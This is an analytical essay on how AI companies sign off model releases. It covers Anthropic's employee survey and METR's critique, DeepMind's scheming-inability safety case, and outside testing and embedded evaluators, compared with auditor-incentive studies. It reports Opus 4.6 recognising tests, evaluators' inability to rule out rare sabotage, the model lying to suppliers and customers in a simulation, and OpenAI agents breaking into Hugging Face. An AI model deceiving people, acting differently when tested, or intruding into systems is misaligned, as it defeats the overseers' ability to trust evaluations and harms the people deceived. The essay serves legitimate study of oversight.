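| Rechecks the alarming answers, and nobody sincere backs down | 3.6 |
| Rechecks the alarming answers, and half of the sincere back down | 1.8 |
| Rechecks everyone, and nobody sincere backs down | 4.0 |
| Rechecks everyone, and half of the sincere back down | 2.0 |

In this example, social pressure during the calls matters much more than the choice of whom to call. Calling only one side lowers the count by 0.4 of an answer, while social pressure lowers it by 1.8. Rechecking everyone under the same pressure raises the count only from 1.8 to 2.0. METR's mild rating is therefore reasonable if the five felt free to stand by their first answers. If they didn't, the follow-up could have removed most of the real dissent.

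How much an outsider can learn from a result of zero depends on the same unknown, the chance that a sincere employee backs down. If sincere employees never back down, four truly alarmed employees would produce a final count of zero only once in 10,000 surveys, so a zero would be strong evidence that few people were worried. If each has a 50% chance of backing down, they would produce a zero 9% of the time. At 90%, they would produce one in more than two thirds of surveys, and it would be very weak evidence. Readers could judge which of these is closest to the truth from the messages Anthropic exchanged with the five employees. A summary written by the company is a poor substitute because it leaves out the tone of the request.

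If instead nobody was truly alarmed and each person had a 10% chance of error, five or more alarming answers would turn up in fewer than 2% of surveys. For Anthropic's account to be right, mistaken alarming answers must have been a good deal more common than that. This is quite possible with an ambiguous question about a hypothetical future tool, but so many errors would also make the question less reliable, and Anthropic would do well to rewrite it and ask everyone again.

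### The Mythos Preview survey and the later cards

Anthropic (2026) asked 18 people a similar question about Claude Mythos Preview, the much stronger model it described in April. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so with three months of scaffolding work. This time Anthropic published the answers without following up with anyone, but it said it suspected the numbers "would go down with a clarifying dialogue", as they had for Opus 4.6.

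Leaving the answers alone was an improvement, but the remark about them rests on weak evidence. In February Anthropic had talked only to people who gave alarming answers, so the number of such answers could only fall or stay the same. The drop is therefore little guide to what would happen if the company asked everybody to clarify their answers.

The two surveys also suggest that this method is imprecise. Before any follow-up, 5 of 16 people (31%) gave alarming answers about Opus 4.6, and 5 of 18 (28%) did so about Mythos Preview. Yet staff put the productivity gain from Mythos Preview at around fourfold, compared with a median of twofold for Opus 4.6. Either the added ability had almost no bearing on whether a model could replace a researcher, or the samples are too small to show the difference, since random variation could easily hide a large change.

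By then the answers also mattered less, because Anthropic had adopted a much higher threshold in February. A model now has to be able to substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or to speed up AI progress dramatically, for instance by doubling its pace. Even if all 18 respondents had said that Mythos Preview could replace an L4, their answers alone would not have put it over the threshold. Anthropic stopped questioning alarming answers once they could no longer block the rule-out by themselves, so its decision not to question them in April is weak evidence of how it would treat answers that could.

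Anthropic's main stated reason for the new rule-out was its Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement, formed by talking to employees and watching them work, that the model did not seem close to substituting for them. Anthropic called this an informed decision whose basis is "inherently difficult" to make legible. It also gave examples of the model's failures. In one session, the model correctly described how Anthropic's software behaved, then confidently claimed the opposite, and admitted its mistake only after the user had it run a test. These examples are useful, but an executive's overall impression lacks the fixed questions and count that allowed METR to criticise the Opus 4.6 survey in detail.

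Other evidence for Mythos Preview was mixed. On Anthropic's own index of ability, its models had been improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the comparison starts. After interviewing the people involved, the company attributed this to human research, but conceded that it could not publish the details that would substantiate the claim. The interviews may well have been accurate, although researchers have reasons to credit themselves rather than AI with a breakthrough.

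A second one-sided check appears in the same system card. In the first weeks of internal use, employees claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic looked into each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than the employee had first thought or different in kind. It acknowledged that its focus on positive claims "provides some selection bias". Apparently, nobody looked for contributions by the model that employees had missed or mistaken for their own. Anthropic deserves credit for this admission, which would have applied equally to the calls it made in February.

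Anthropic based its rule-out for Claude Opus 4.8, a later model from 2026, on a comparison with other models. It reasoned that the model's abilities fell between those of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, so it did not advance the frontier or change the overall assessment in the latest Risk Report. This reasoning is sound in that a model weaker than one already judged acceptable needs less new evidence, but any mistake in the earlier judgement carries over. The latest Risk Report was still the one from February, whose argument about automated research relied on the survey of 16 employees.

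Anthropic's new Risk Report, issued in August, again covers automated AI research. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) says that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review but had not, and recommends that it do so at least next time. Without such a review, outsiders have no list of the newer report's faults comparable to METR's.

### How to run the survey better

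None of the faults METR found is hard to fix, and METR proposed remedies for several. It asked for more participants, neutral wording, and a description of how much access each person had had to the model and for how long. It also asked for either an answer option for very low probabilities, such as "under 1%", or a blank where respondents could write any percentage.

A neutrally worded survey needn't mention a safety level in its title. The key question could be, "What is the probability that, three months from now, this model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher in your area?" The survey should define "all the work" and specify which improvements to assume, because Anthropic's five respondents apparently had different things in mind. A pilot with a few employees outside the final sample would catch most misunderstandings before they affect the results.

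Asking for a percentage also lets the company check how good respondents are at forecasting. It can add questions whose answers will be known later, such as whether the model will complete a particular project unaided within three months, and score the forecasts afterwards. The next survey can then give more weight to people whose 10% forecasts came true about one time in ten. This would partly address METR's doubt about employees' judgement. A larger sample alone would not, because many people can make the same mistake.

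Anonymity protects respondents from being asked "did you really mean this?", but it also prevents legitimate questions about contradictory answers. A company can solve this by having someone outside the release team hold the names and pass on questions and replies under code numbers. In a group of 16, this would offer little protection, because anyone who knew a respondent's team could identify them if they were its only member in the survey. This is another reason to use a larger sample. The company would also need to report job areas and hours of use only in broad bands, which would remove some of the detail METR wanted.

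Before the answers arrive, the company should write a rule for which ones to recheck, and the rule should cover answers on either side of the question. The simplest rule is to recheck everybody, which for Opus 4.6 would have meant eleven more short conversations. In a larger survey, the company could recheck every contradictory set of answers, whichever way it leans, plus a random sample of the rest. The person asking shouldn't know the first answer or have a stake in the launch, and should put the same written question to everyone. The company should then publish both sets of answers. Anthropic did publish its first set, and without it neither METR nor the critics would have known there was anything to ask about.

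The company also has to decide in advance which result would count as crossing the threshold. If one alarming first answer among 16 people were enough, a 10% error rate would trigger the rule 81% of the time even when nobody was truly alarmed. Requiring four would cut that to 7%, and would still catch 88% of the cases in which four people are sincerely alarmed. If people gave percentages rather than yes or no answers, the rule could treat the threshold as crossed when the average forecast exceeds, say, 10%.

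Because the survey was new and exploratory, Anthropic might fairly object that a rigid number would have given the answers too much weight. The rule could leave the launch decision open and only require the company to apply the stronger safeguards unless the Responsible Scaling Officer explains in writing, before the release and with the original answers attached, why the answers are wrong. Under the rule of four, the first five answers about Opus 4.6 would have triggered that requirement. Anthropic could still have argued that the five respondents had misread the question, but it would have been arguing against a standard it set before it knew the result.

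## What outside reviewers found when they checked a company's safety argument

METR found the faults in Anthropic's staff survey by reviewing material that people inside the company had already checked. If an outsider who gains nothing from a launch finds gaps that a company's own reviewers missed in the same documents, the first review supported its conclusion less well than the company implied. The first reviewers may still have been sincere. They may have been short of time, or too close to the work to notice an assumption that all their colleagues shared. The conclusion may also be true, as METR thought Anthropic's was.

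Comparing two reviewers' lists of gaps also gives a rough idea of how many both have missed. Suppose a company's reviewers record 12 gaps and outsiders record 15, with six on both lists. The company's reviewers caught six of the outsiders' 15, or 40%. If they catch 40% of all gaps, the 12 they found would be part of a total of about 30. The two lists together contain 21, so both groups missed about nine. This assumes that the groups worked independently and that all gaps are equally easy to spot. If some gaps are hard for everyone to spot, the true number is higher. The method also needs a list of the doubts that the company's own reviewers raised.

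### DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This one concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind did not try to prove that the model had no such aims. It argued that the model lacked the ability to do severe harm in pursuit of them:

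1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning a working knowledge of its own circumstances.
2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

If both statements are true, the conclusion follows. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined whether they are in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers with backgrounds in system safety, machine learning and AI governance each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They used DeepMind's paper, its published safety framework and the model card. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers had little other contact with the company.

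Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and noted concerns, so that no one could influence the others. The team then worked out what the case covered and made its own list of ways a model used inside Google could cause severe harm. Two members each took one branch of the argument, checked every step, and criticised each other's work. The team then wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments for why the safety case might not justify deployment.

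The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro, or whether it was only exploratory research. This is the most serious gap for judging a sign-off, because outsiders cannot learn anything about an approval from even an excellent safety case if the approver never relied on it.

DeepMind also left important terms undefined. It did not specify how much damage counts as "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They didn't know whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android and Gmail.

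The reviewers objected to the first step of the argument. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need the same skill. It labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing the model to employees. They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code and lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In both cases, access to a sensitive system and a failure of ordinary controls were enough to cause severe harm without stealth.

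Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion line. The loss from the CrowdStrike outage is above it, but DeepMind could reply that the outage still wasn't severe harm, which it has elsewhere described as harm to humanity on a significant scale. The dispute can't be settled until DeepMind says how much harm it means, which supports the reviewers' complaint about definitions.

The second step rests on DeepMind's tests. The reviewers asked how much more likely the results would be if the model lacked the dangerous ability than if it had it. They judged the results moderate evidence that the model fell short of top human stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. DeepMind hadn't shown that the model had performed as well as it could. The company had listed several doubts of its own but, without estimating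 their size, judged that the case would still hold for the near future.

There are reasons to give these findings somewhat less weight. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, which counters the authors' wish to believe their own argument but can create the opposite bias. They applied the standards for a deployment decision to what may have been a research paper. Robin Bloomfield, one of the six reviewers, also helped develop the review method they used, and one aim of the project was to investigate the value of outside review. The reviewers did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme, and they praised DeepMind for being unusually open about its reasoning. Even so, their finding that the first step lacks evidence doesn't depend on their attitude, because anyone can check it against the paper.

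For future reviews, Barrett and colleagues recommend that the company state which decision a safety case supports, define the harm and the system, and explain what would make the case expire. They also recommend that reviewers analyze the risks themselves before reading the company's analysis, and ask the company which parts of its argument it considers weakest. If some evidence must stay confidential, the company should say that it exists and show it to trusted outsiders. In this review, the team spent much of its time reconstructing what DeepMind might have meant. With closer contact, it could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information.

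### METR's terms

METR had far more access to Anthropic than Barrett's team had to DeepMind, but accepted limits on what it could publish. Its review of the automated-research section of the February Risk Report officially began on 6 March 2026. Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public document with the survey questions, some results from its monitoring of the pace of AI research, and an internal review of the report. The team could discuss these with Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April, and two finished versions on 27 April.

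METR and Anthropic had a mutual non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked the text before publication. METR says the check was mainly for removing sensitive information and that METR could have told readers about any redactions, though Anthropic made none. Anthropic also had a general right to veto the review because the two organisations were still piloting the process. METR said it aimed to move towards agreements that allow redactions but no veto.

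Even an unused veto can influence a review, because evaluators who want to be invited back may soften a draft before the company sees it. METR's published criticism of the survey suggests that METR didn't soften its draft much. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if none had been published. A greater limitation was that the review began after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, so it could correct the company's argument but came too late to inform the launch.

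METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for assessing gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download, and recommended clearer criteria for the Preparedness Framework's thresholds. METR's account of how OpenAI followed up originally mentioned differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because it considers drafts confidential. METR agreed, disclosed the removal, and said its conclusions hadn't changed. Changes between drafts are among the best signs that a review had some effect, so by keeping drafts confidential, OpenAI withholds evidence that could have worked in its favour.

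These terms are still better than METR's earliest ones. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations, and says nobody should claim that METR "audited" either model. METR had no right to share its findings with outsiders, and there was no formal expectation that they would inform deployment. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in 2025, it could read the unredacted text and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and interview key employees.

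### Three days with Opus 4.6

Outsiders who tested Opus 4.6 before its launch had very little time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent three working days testing whether an early version would sabotage AI safety research, and found no sabotage. Anthropic printed the institute's summary in the system card, including the caveats that the institute had tried a limited number of scenarios and that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when confident that nobody would catch it.

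The institute also found that Opus 4.6 was good at recognising tests. When shown two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. It recognised a single test conversation as a test 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5%. Yet it mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so the lack of such a mention is weak evidence that the model has not recognised a test.

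A clean result is weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model sabotages 1% of the tasks it believes are real, and testers give it 200 tasks. If it never recognises a test, the chance of seeing no sabotage is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. If it recognises 45.5% of the tests and behaves well in those, only the other 109 can reveal sabotage, and the chance of a clean result rises to 33%. Opus 4.6 may recognise fewer than 45.5% of tests when nobody asks it to look for them, so this example probably overstates the effect.

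Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received one early version of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January. The system card was public by 6 February. In preliminary tests, Apollo saw no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it would learn little without substantial new experiments, which would have taken significant time, so it gave no formal assessment. In the summary it co-wrote for the system card, Apollo told readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

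Apollo could have truthfully reported only that it had found nothing egregious, and many readers would have taken that as approval. Its refusal is good evidence that its endorsements depend on what it finds. But the refusal didn't delay the launch, because Anthropic did not need Apollo's agreement. An employee whose sign-off the company requires would find it much harder to say "I can't tell", since that could make colleagues miss their launch date.

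The institute rarely saw the model say it suspected a test, whereas Apollo saw this often. They used different scenarios, and perhaps different early versions of the model, so both findings can be right. A company that had asked only one of them would have been misled about how openly the model discusses its suspicions.

Andon Labs, a third outside tester, was measuring how well Opus 4.6 could run a simulated vending-machine business when it noticed the model colluding on prices and lying to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. This behaviour is less surprising given that the instructions told the model to do whatever it took to maximise profits, but it still shows why outside testers need time to look beyond the agreed tests.

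Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in the summer of 2026, reports that some testers say they now get days instead of weeks before a release. Several testers often have to share one connection to the model, and its use is capped. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed the fact that the arrangement is voluntary, which means testers "have to stay on [the companies'] good side". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argued that outsiders should test models during training, because a misaligned model can do harm before its public release.

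### A proposal for proper audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a more formal system, in which auditors would use non-public information to check a company's safety claims. They would examine the whole organisation, including its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. The audit would therefore cover the sign-offs themselves, whereas the testers of Opus 4.6 examined only the model.

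The proposal grades audits by how much an outsider can rely on them:

| AI Assurance Level | What it offers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly covers a particular system | The best current practice, proposed as a baseline for all advanced AI |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of its risks | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
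| 3 | Takes fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

By this scale, even the best outside reviews at the start of 2026 could not rule out that a company had deceived its reviewers. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties, observe cooling-off periods when moving to or from AI companies, and work under standard terms so that companies can't seek out a lenient reviewer. Auditors should state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding should lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

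Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which already assess AI companies and might get more work if audits became normal. This is a reason to scrutinize how much auditing they recommend, but it doesn't explain why they would propose a body that could discipline auditors.

### Embedded evaluators in late 2026

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. On 29 September, the leading AI companies signed a White House accord. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the accord is voluntary and encourages each company to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord left open who would pay the evaluators, what they could see, and whom they would report to.

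Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consultancy. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and that the two firms already ran a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do the job well, but if it writes a harsh report, it could lose other business with Anthropic as well as this contract. Researchers in another industry have run an experiment on how payment affects auditors.

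Publication rights were also in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

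On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space and company computers. It also gave up its veto over what METR publishes, which had still applied to a review METR finished less than six months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

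OpenAI followed on 16 November. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors and set out rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of what one of them will do. METR's terms at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI differ most on talking to employees:

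| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Talking to employees | Employees can share information as they would with a colleague, outside a few set categories | OpenAI approves the employees; if others make contact, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation |
| What the company withholds | Customer data, privileged legal material and details of model architecture | Material it can't share for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
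| Control over reports | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes Apollo's statement that it can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This term matters especially for sign-offs. If a reviewer told Apollo that they had approved a model against their own judgement, documents would seldom prove it, so publication would depend on OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

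Employees may also be wary of talking. OpenAI fired three people in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believe they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

Apollo's assignment is also narrower than an audit. Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind it. None of these questions covers how OpenAI decides to launch a model. METR is better placed to study approvals because it can publish on Anthropic's practices and incidents as well as its models.

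thezvi welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls much of what the assessors can investigate, and sets different terms for each. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the pilot to its commitments under the White House accord and called it a first phase. The published reports will be a better test of the arrangement than the announcements.

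### Whether a company can judge itself

In *The Watchtower Imperative*, which is mainly about harms to users of different ages, Williams and Scurrell (2026) call self-evaluation "structurally incapable of ensuring safety". They give three reasons. Companies that want to launch a model design tests to confirm that it is ready. Their testers, mostly adult technical professionals, look for failures they can imagine. And testing before a launch misses harms that emerge as users and attackers change their behaviour.

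Taken literally, the claim also counts against outside review, which can't ensure safety either. Two of the three reasons describe faults a company could fix by hiring different testers, such as child psychologists, and by continuing to test after launch. The third, the incentive to launch, is hard to remove from inside. Williams and Scurrell concede that companies can capture outside evaluators and that audits can become a formality. They leave it to future research to measure how many more failures outsiders catch.

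Insiders have much more access and knowledge than outside reviewers. Anthropic's staff discovered the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview by working with it every day. The UK institute's three days of tests on Opus 4.6 largely confirmed what Anthropic had already found. After the attack on Hugging Face, three outside investigators had only six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

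None of the reviews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.6 showed that a company's main conclusion was false. The companies may have been right, but they chose what to publish or share, and a company that expected a damaging review could have shared less. Outsiders were most useful in checking whether the evidence supported the conclusion. Barrett's team found from public documents alone that a central premise had almost no evidence behind it, and METR could tell just by reading the questionnaire that "unlikely" could mean a 49% chance. People inside both companies could have spotted these problems, so the outsiders' contribution was their willingness to press the point.

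Outside reviewers would be more useful if companies gave them the full safety argument before launch and had to answer their objections in writing. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their kind of review could go faster. Their six reviewers did about four person-months of work, which the same team could in principle finish in about three weeks working full time. Apollo had less than two weeks with Opus 4.6 before the system card appeared.

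## Experiments and field data on payment, deadlines and repeated applications

Nobody knows how often an AI safety review would have ended differently if the reviewers had been given another week or been paid by someone else. Each company releases only a few major models a year, each in different circumstances, and keeps most of what happened private. To measure a deadline's effect, a researcher needs many similar decisions, some made under the deadline and some without it, and a way to find out later which approvals were mistakes. Records from pollution auditors, patent examiners and drug regulators come much closer to meeting these requirements.

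Their work differs from AI safety review in ways that limit what their records can prove about it:

| Reviewers | Decisions studied | Standard | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution auditors in Gujarat, India | Readings from 473 plants over two years | A numerical limit for each pollutant | A second team can measure the same chimney within days |
| US patent examiners | 1.4 million applications | Legal tests, such as whether an invention is new | A court can cancel a bad patent |
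| US drug regulators | 337 new drugs | Evidence that a drug is safe and effective | Doctors report side effects for years afterwards |
| Safety reviewers at an AI company | A small number of releases a year | Mostly words, such as safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk | An incident, if anyone traces it to the model |

### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit an annual environmental audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and water, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, much as Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it.

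The court that created the scheme required auditors to renew their certificates every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years running, and made a false report grounds for losing a certificate. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements and made up the numbers.

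In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Of all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, they randomly moved 233 to the new arrangement and left 240 on the old one. They assigned each of the 233 plants a random auditor, whom the plant had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' got 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

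Late in the second year, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants under the old arrangement, whose auditors did not know the plants might be rechecked. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant, and that 73% were in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit, so the auditors had been choosing numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

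The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old one, 56% of pollutant levels were within the limits according to the engineers' readings and 84.5% according to the auditors', so at least a third of the readings that auditors called compliant were not. Under the new one, the figures were about 62% and 67%, and the minimum share of compliant reports that were false fell to about 8%. An auditor's report of compliance was therefore much stronger evidence than before, although some auditors still skewed their readings.

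In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two and still found that it reported higher pollution where the plant was not paying. The improvement therefore did not come from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. This may be the trial's most important result for judging sign-offs, because it means a reviewer's good character is not much of a safeguard if the terms of the job reward a lenient answer.

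About six months after the last audits, the plants had also cut their pollution to 0.21 standard deviations below that of plants on the old arrangement, and the dirtiest had cut the most. Plant owners had reason to worry about an accurate report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity at least once to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the trial, and it kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

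The trial can't show which of the four changes caused the improvement, because every plant on the new arrangement got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant can secretly top up a centrally paid auditor's fee if nobody rechecks the readings. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency stays valuable even with some rechecking. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory work will keep inventing readings. An AI company that adopted only one of these measures shouldn't expect an improvement close to 80%.

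Something similar could work for outside evaluators of AI models. A fund that several companies pay into could choose the evaluators, and a second group could rerun a random 20% of their tests. The rechecks could be more exact than in Gujarat, because a company can keep an unchanged copy of the model, while a chimney's emissions vary from day to day. The second group would need to sample tests within each release, though. If it rechecked a random 20% of whole reviews instead, and a company released five models a year, there would be a 33% chance that none of the five was rechecked.

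Rerunning tests would catch a false score, but not a lenient reading of an ambiguous one. The Gujarat auditors only had to report a number and compare it with a limit. No instrument measures the true risk of a model, so nobody can base a safety reviewer's pay on the accuracy of the estimate. The trial is also of little help with reviewers who are employees, because the company necessarily chooses and pays them.

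Duflo and colleagues mention an idea from economic theory that could get around the missing measurement. An employer secretly changes the conditions at random and checks whether the monitor reports the change. An AI company could occasionally mix an invented file, with a result that ought to stop a launch, into the real ones. This would be close to a direct test of whether a review is a genuine assessment. A reviewer who wrongly approves 20% of such files would have only an 11% chance of catching ten out of ten. The files would have to be convincing, and someone would have to reveal that they were invented before anybody acted on them.

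### Whether reviewers believe their own biased answers

A Gujarat auditor who reported a reading without taking it knew that the number was invented. A safety reviewer usually looks at real evidence and forms an opinion, but working for the company may already have shifted that opinion.

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) compared what people with a conflict of interest said publicly with what they judged privately. They affiliated participants with a party that had a stake in the answer, and gave them clear incentives to be objective in some of their judgements. Participants who were only misreporting their views to help their side should have stopped when they had an incentive to be objective. The bias persisted, and private judgements were consistent with public ones. Moore and colleagues concluded that the participants believed their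 biased assessments.

Suppose people with no stake rate a model's risk at 6 out of 10, and the company's own reviewers report 4. If the reviewers privately think it is 6, a confidential questionnaire or a guarantee of their jobs could lead them to say so. But if they really think it is 4, confidentiality won't change their answer, and the company needs reviewers with a different relationship to it. The experiments point to the second case, in which reviewers believe the lower figure they report.

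This also limits the value of having reviewers write down their views before a meeting, because their first estimates may already lean the company's way. The same psychologists, with Philip Tetlock, had earlier called the process "moral seduction". *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If so, a reviewer's sincere statement that the launch date made no difference is rather weak evidence.

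The laboratory results seem to conflict with the trial in Gujarat, where auditors became far more truthful once their incentives changed. Duflo and colleagues noticed this tension, and the trial was partly a test of an earlier suggestion by some of these psychologists that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

Both findings can be right. A reading of 240 against a limit of 150 leaves little room for sincere disagreement, so most of the bias in Gujarat was probably fabrication, which rechecks and pay can deter. The new arrangement also ended the auditors' ties to the plants, whereas the laboratory participants kept their affiliation and only gained a reason to be accurate. In safety review, the Gujarat result is the better guide to whether staff report test scores honestly, and the laboratory result to what they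 conclude from ambiguous scores.

Affiliations formed in an experiment are brief, and their stakes are low. A safety reviewer may have years of loyalty to colleagues and own many of the company's shares, which could increase the bias. The reviewer also has expertise and a professional reputation, which could reduce it. Laboratory experiments can therefore show that conflicts of interest change sincere opinions, but not how much they change them at an AI company.

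A company could check its own reviewers for bias by giving the same evidence to a group of them and a group of outsiders with no stake in the launch, asking everyone for a private estimate of the risk, and comparing the averages. A difference would not prove bias, because insiders also know the model better. But that knowledge would be a poor explanation if insiders consistently gave their own company's models lower risk estimates than a competitor's, based on equally detailed files.

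### Fewer hours for each patent application

US patent examiners are allotted an average of 19 hours to read an application, search for earlier inventions that resemble it and decide whether it deserves a patent. Frakes and Wasserman, two law professors, explain that the law presumes an application meets the requirements when it arrives, so an examiner has to find a reason to refuse it. An examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason is likely to grant the patent.

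Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat had already found that experienced examiners grant more patents, with some evidence that this wasn't just because stricter examiners quit, according to the patent law blog Written Description (2014). But each promotion also cuts the time an examiner gets per application by 10 to 15%, and examiners in the top grade get about half as long as those in the bottom one. A simple comparison of junior and senior examiners therefore can't show whether experience or haste explains the extra grants.

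To separate the two, Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed individual examiners through a series of promotions. Comparing examiners with themselves removes lasting differences between people, such as a strict temperament. The timing helps to separate haste from experience, because experience builds up gradually, while the hours allotted per application drop on the date of the promotion. If an examiner's grant rate rises from 60% to 61% over a year and then jumps to 64% in the month after a promotion, one more month of practice is an unlikely cause, especially if the same thing happens at the next promotion and to thousands of other examiners.

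Frakes and Wasserman found that after promotions, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. The additional patents were of below-average quality, which fits the idea that weak applications were getting through. Without that finding, the extra grants might only have meant that hurried examiners had stopped raising trivial objections to good inventions.

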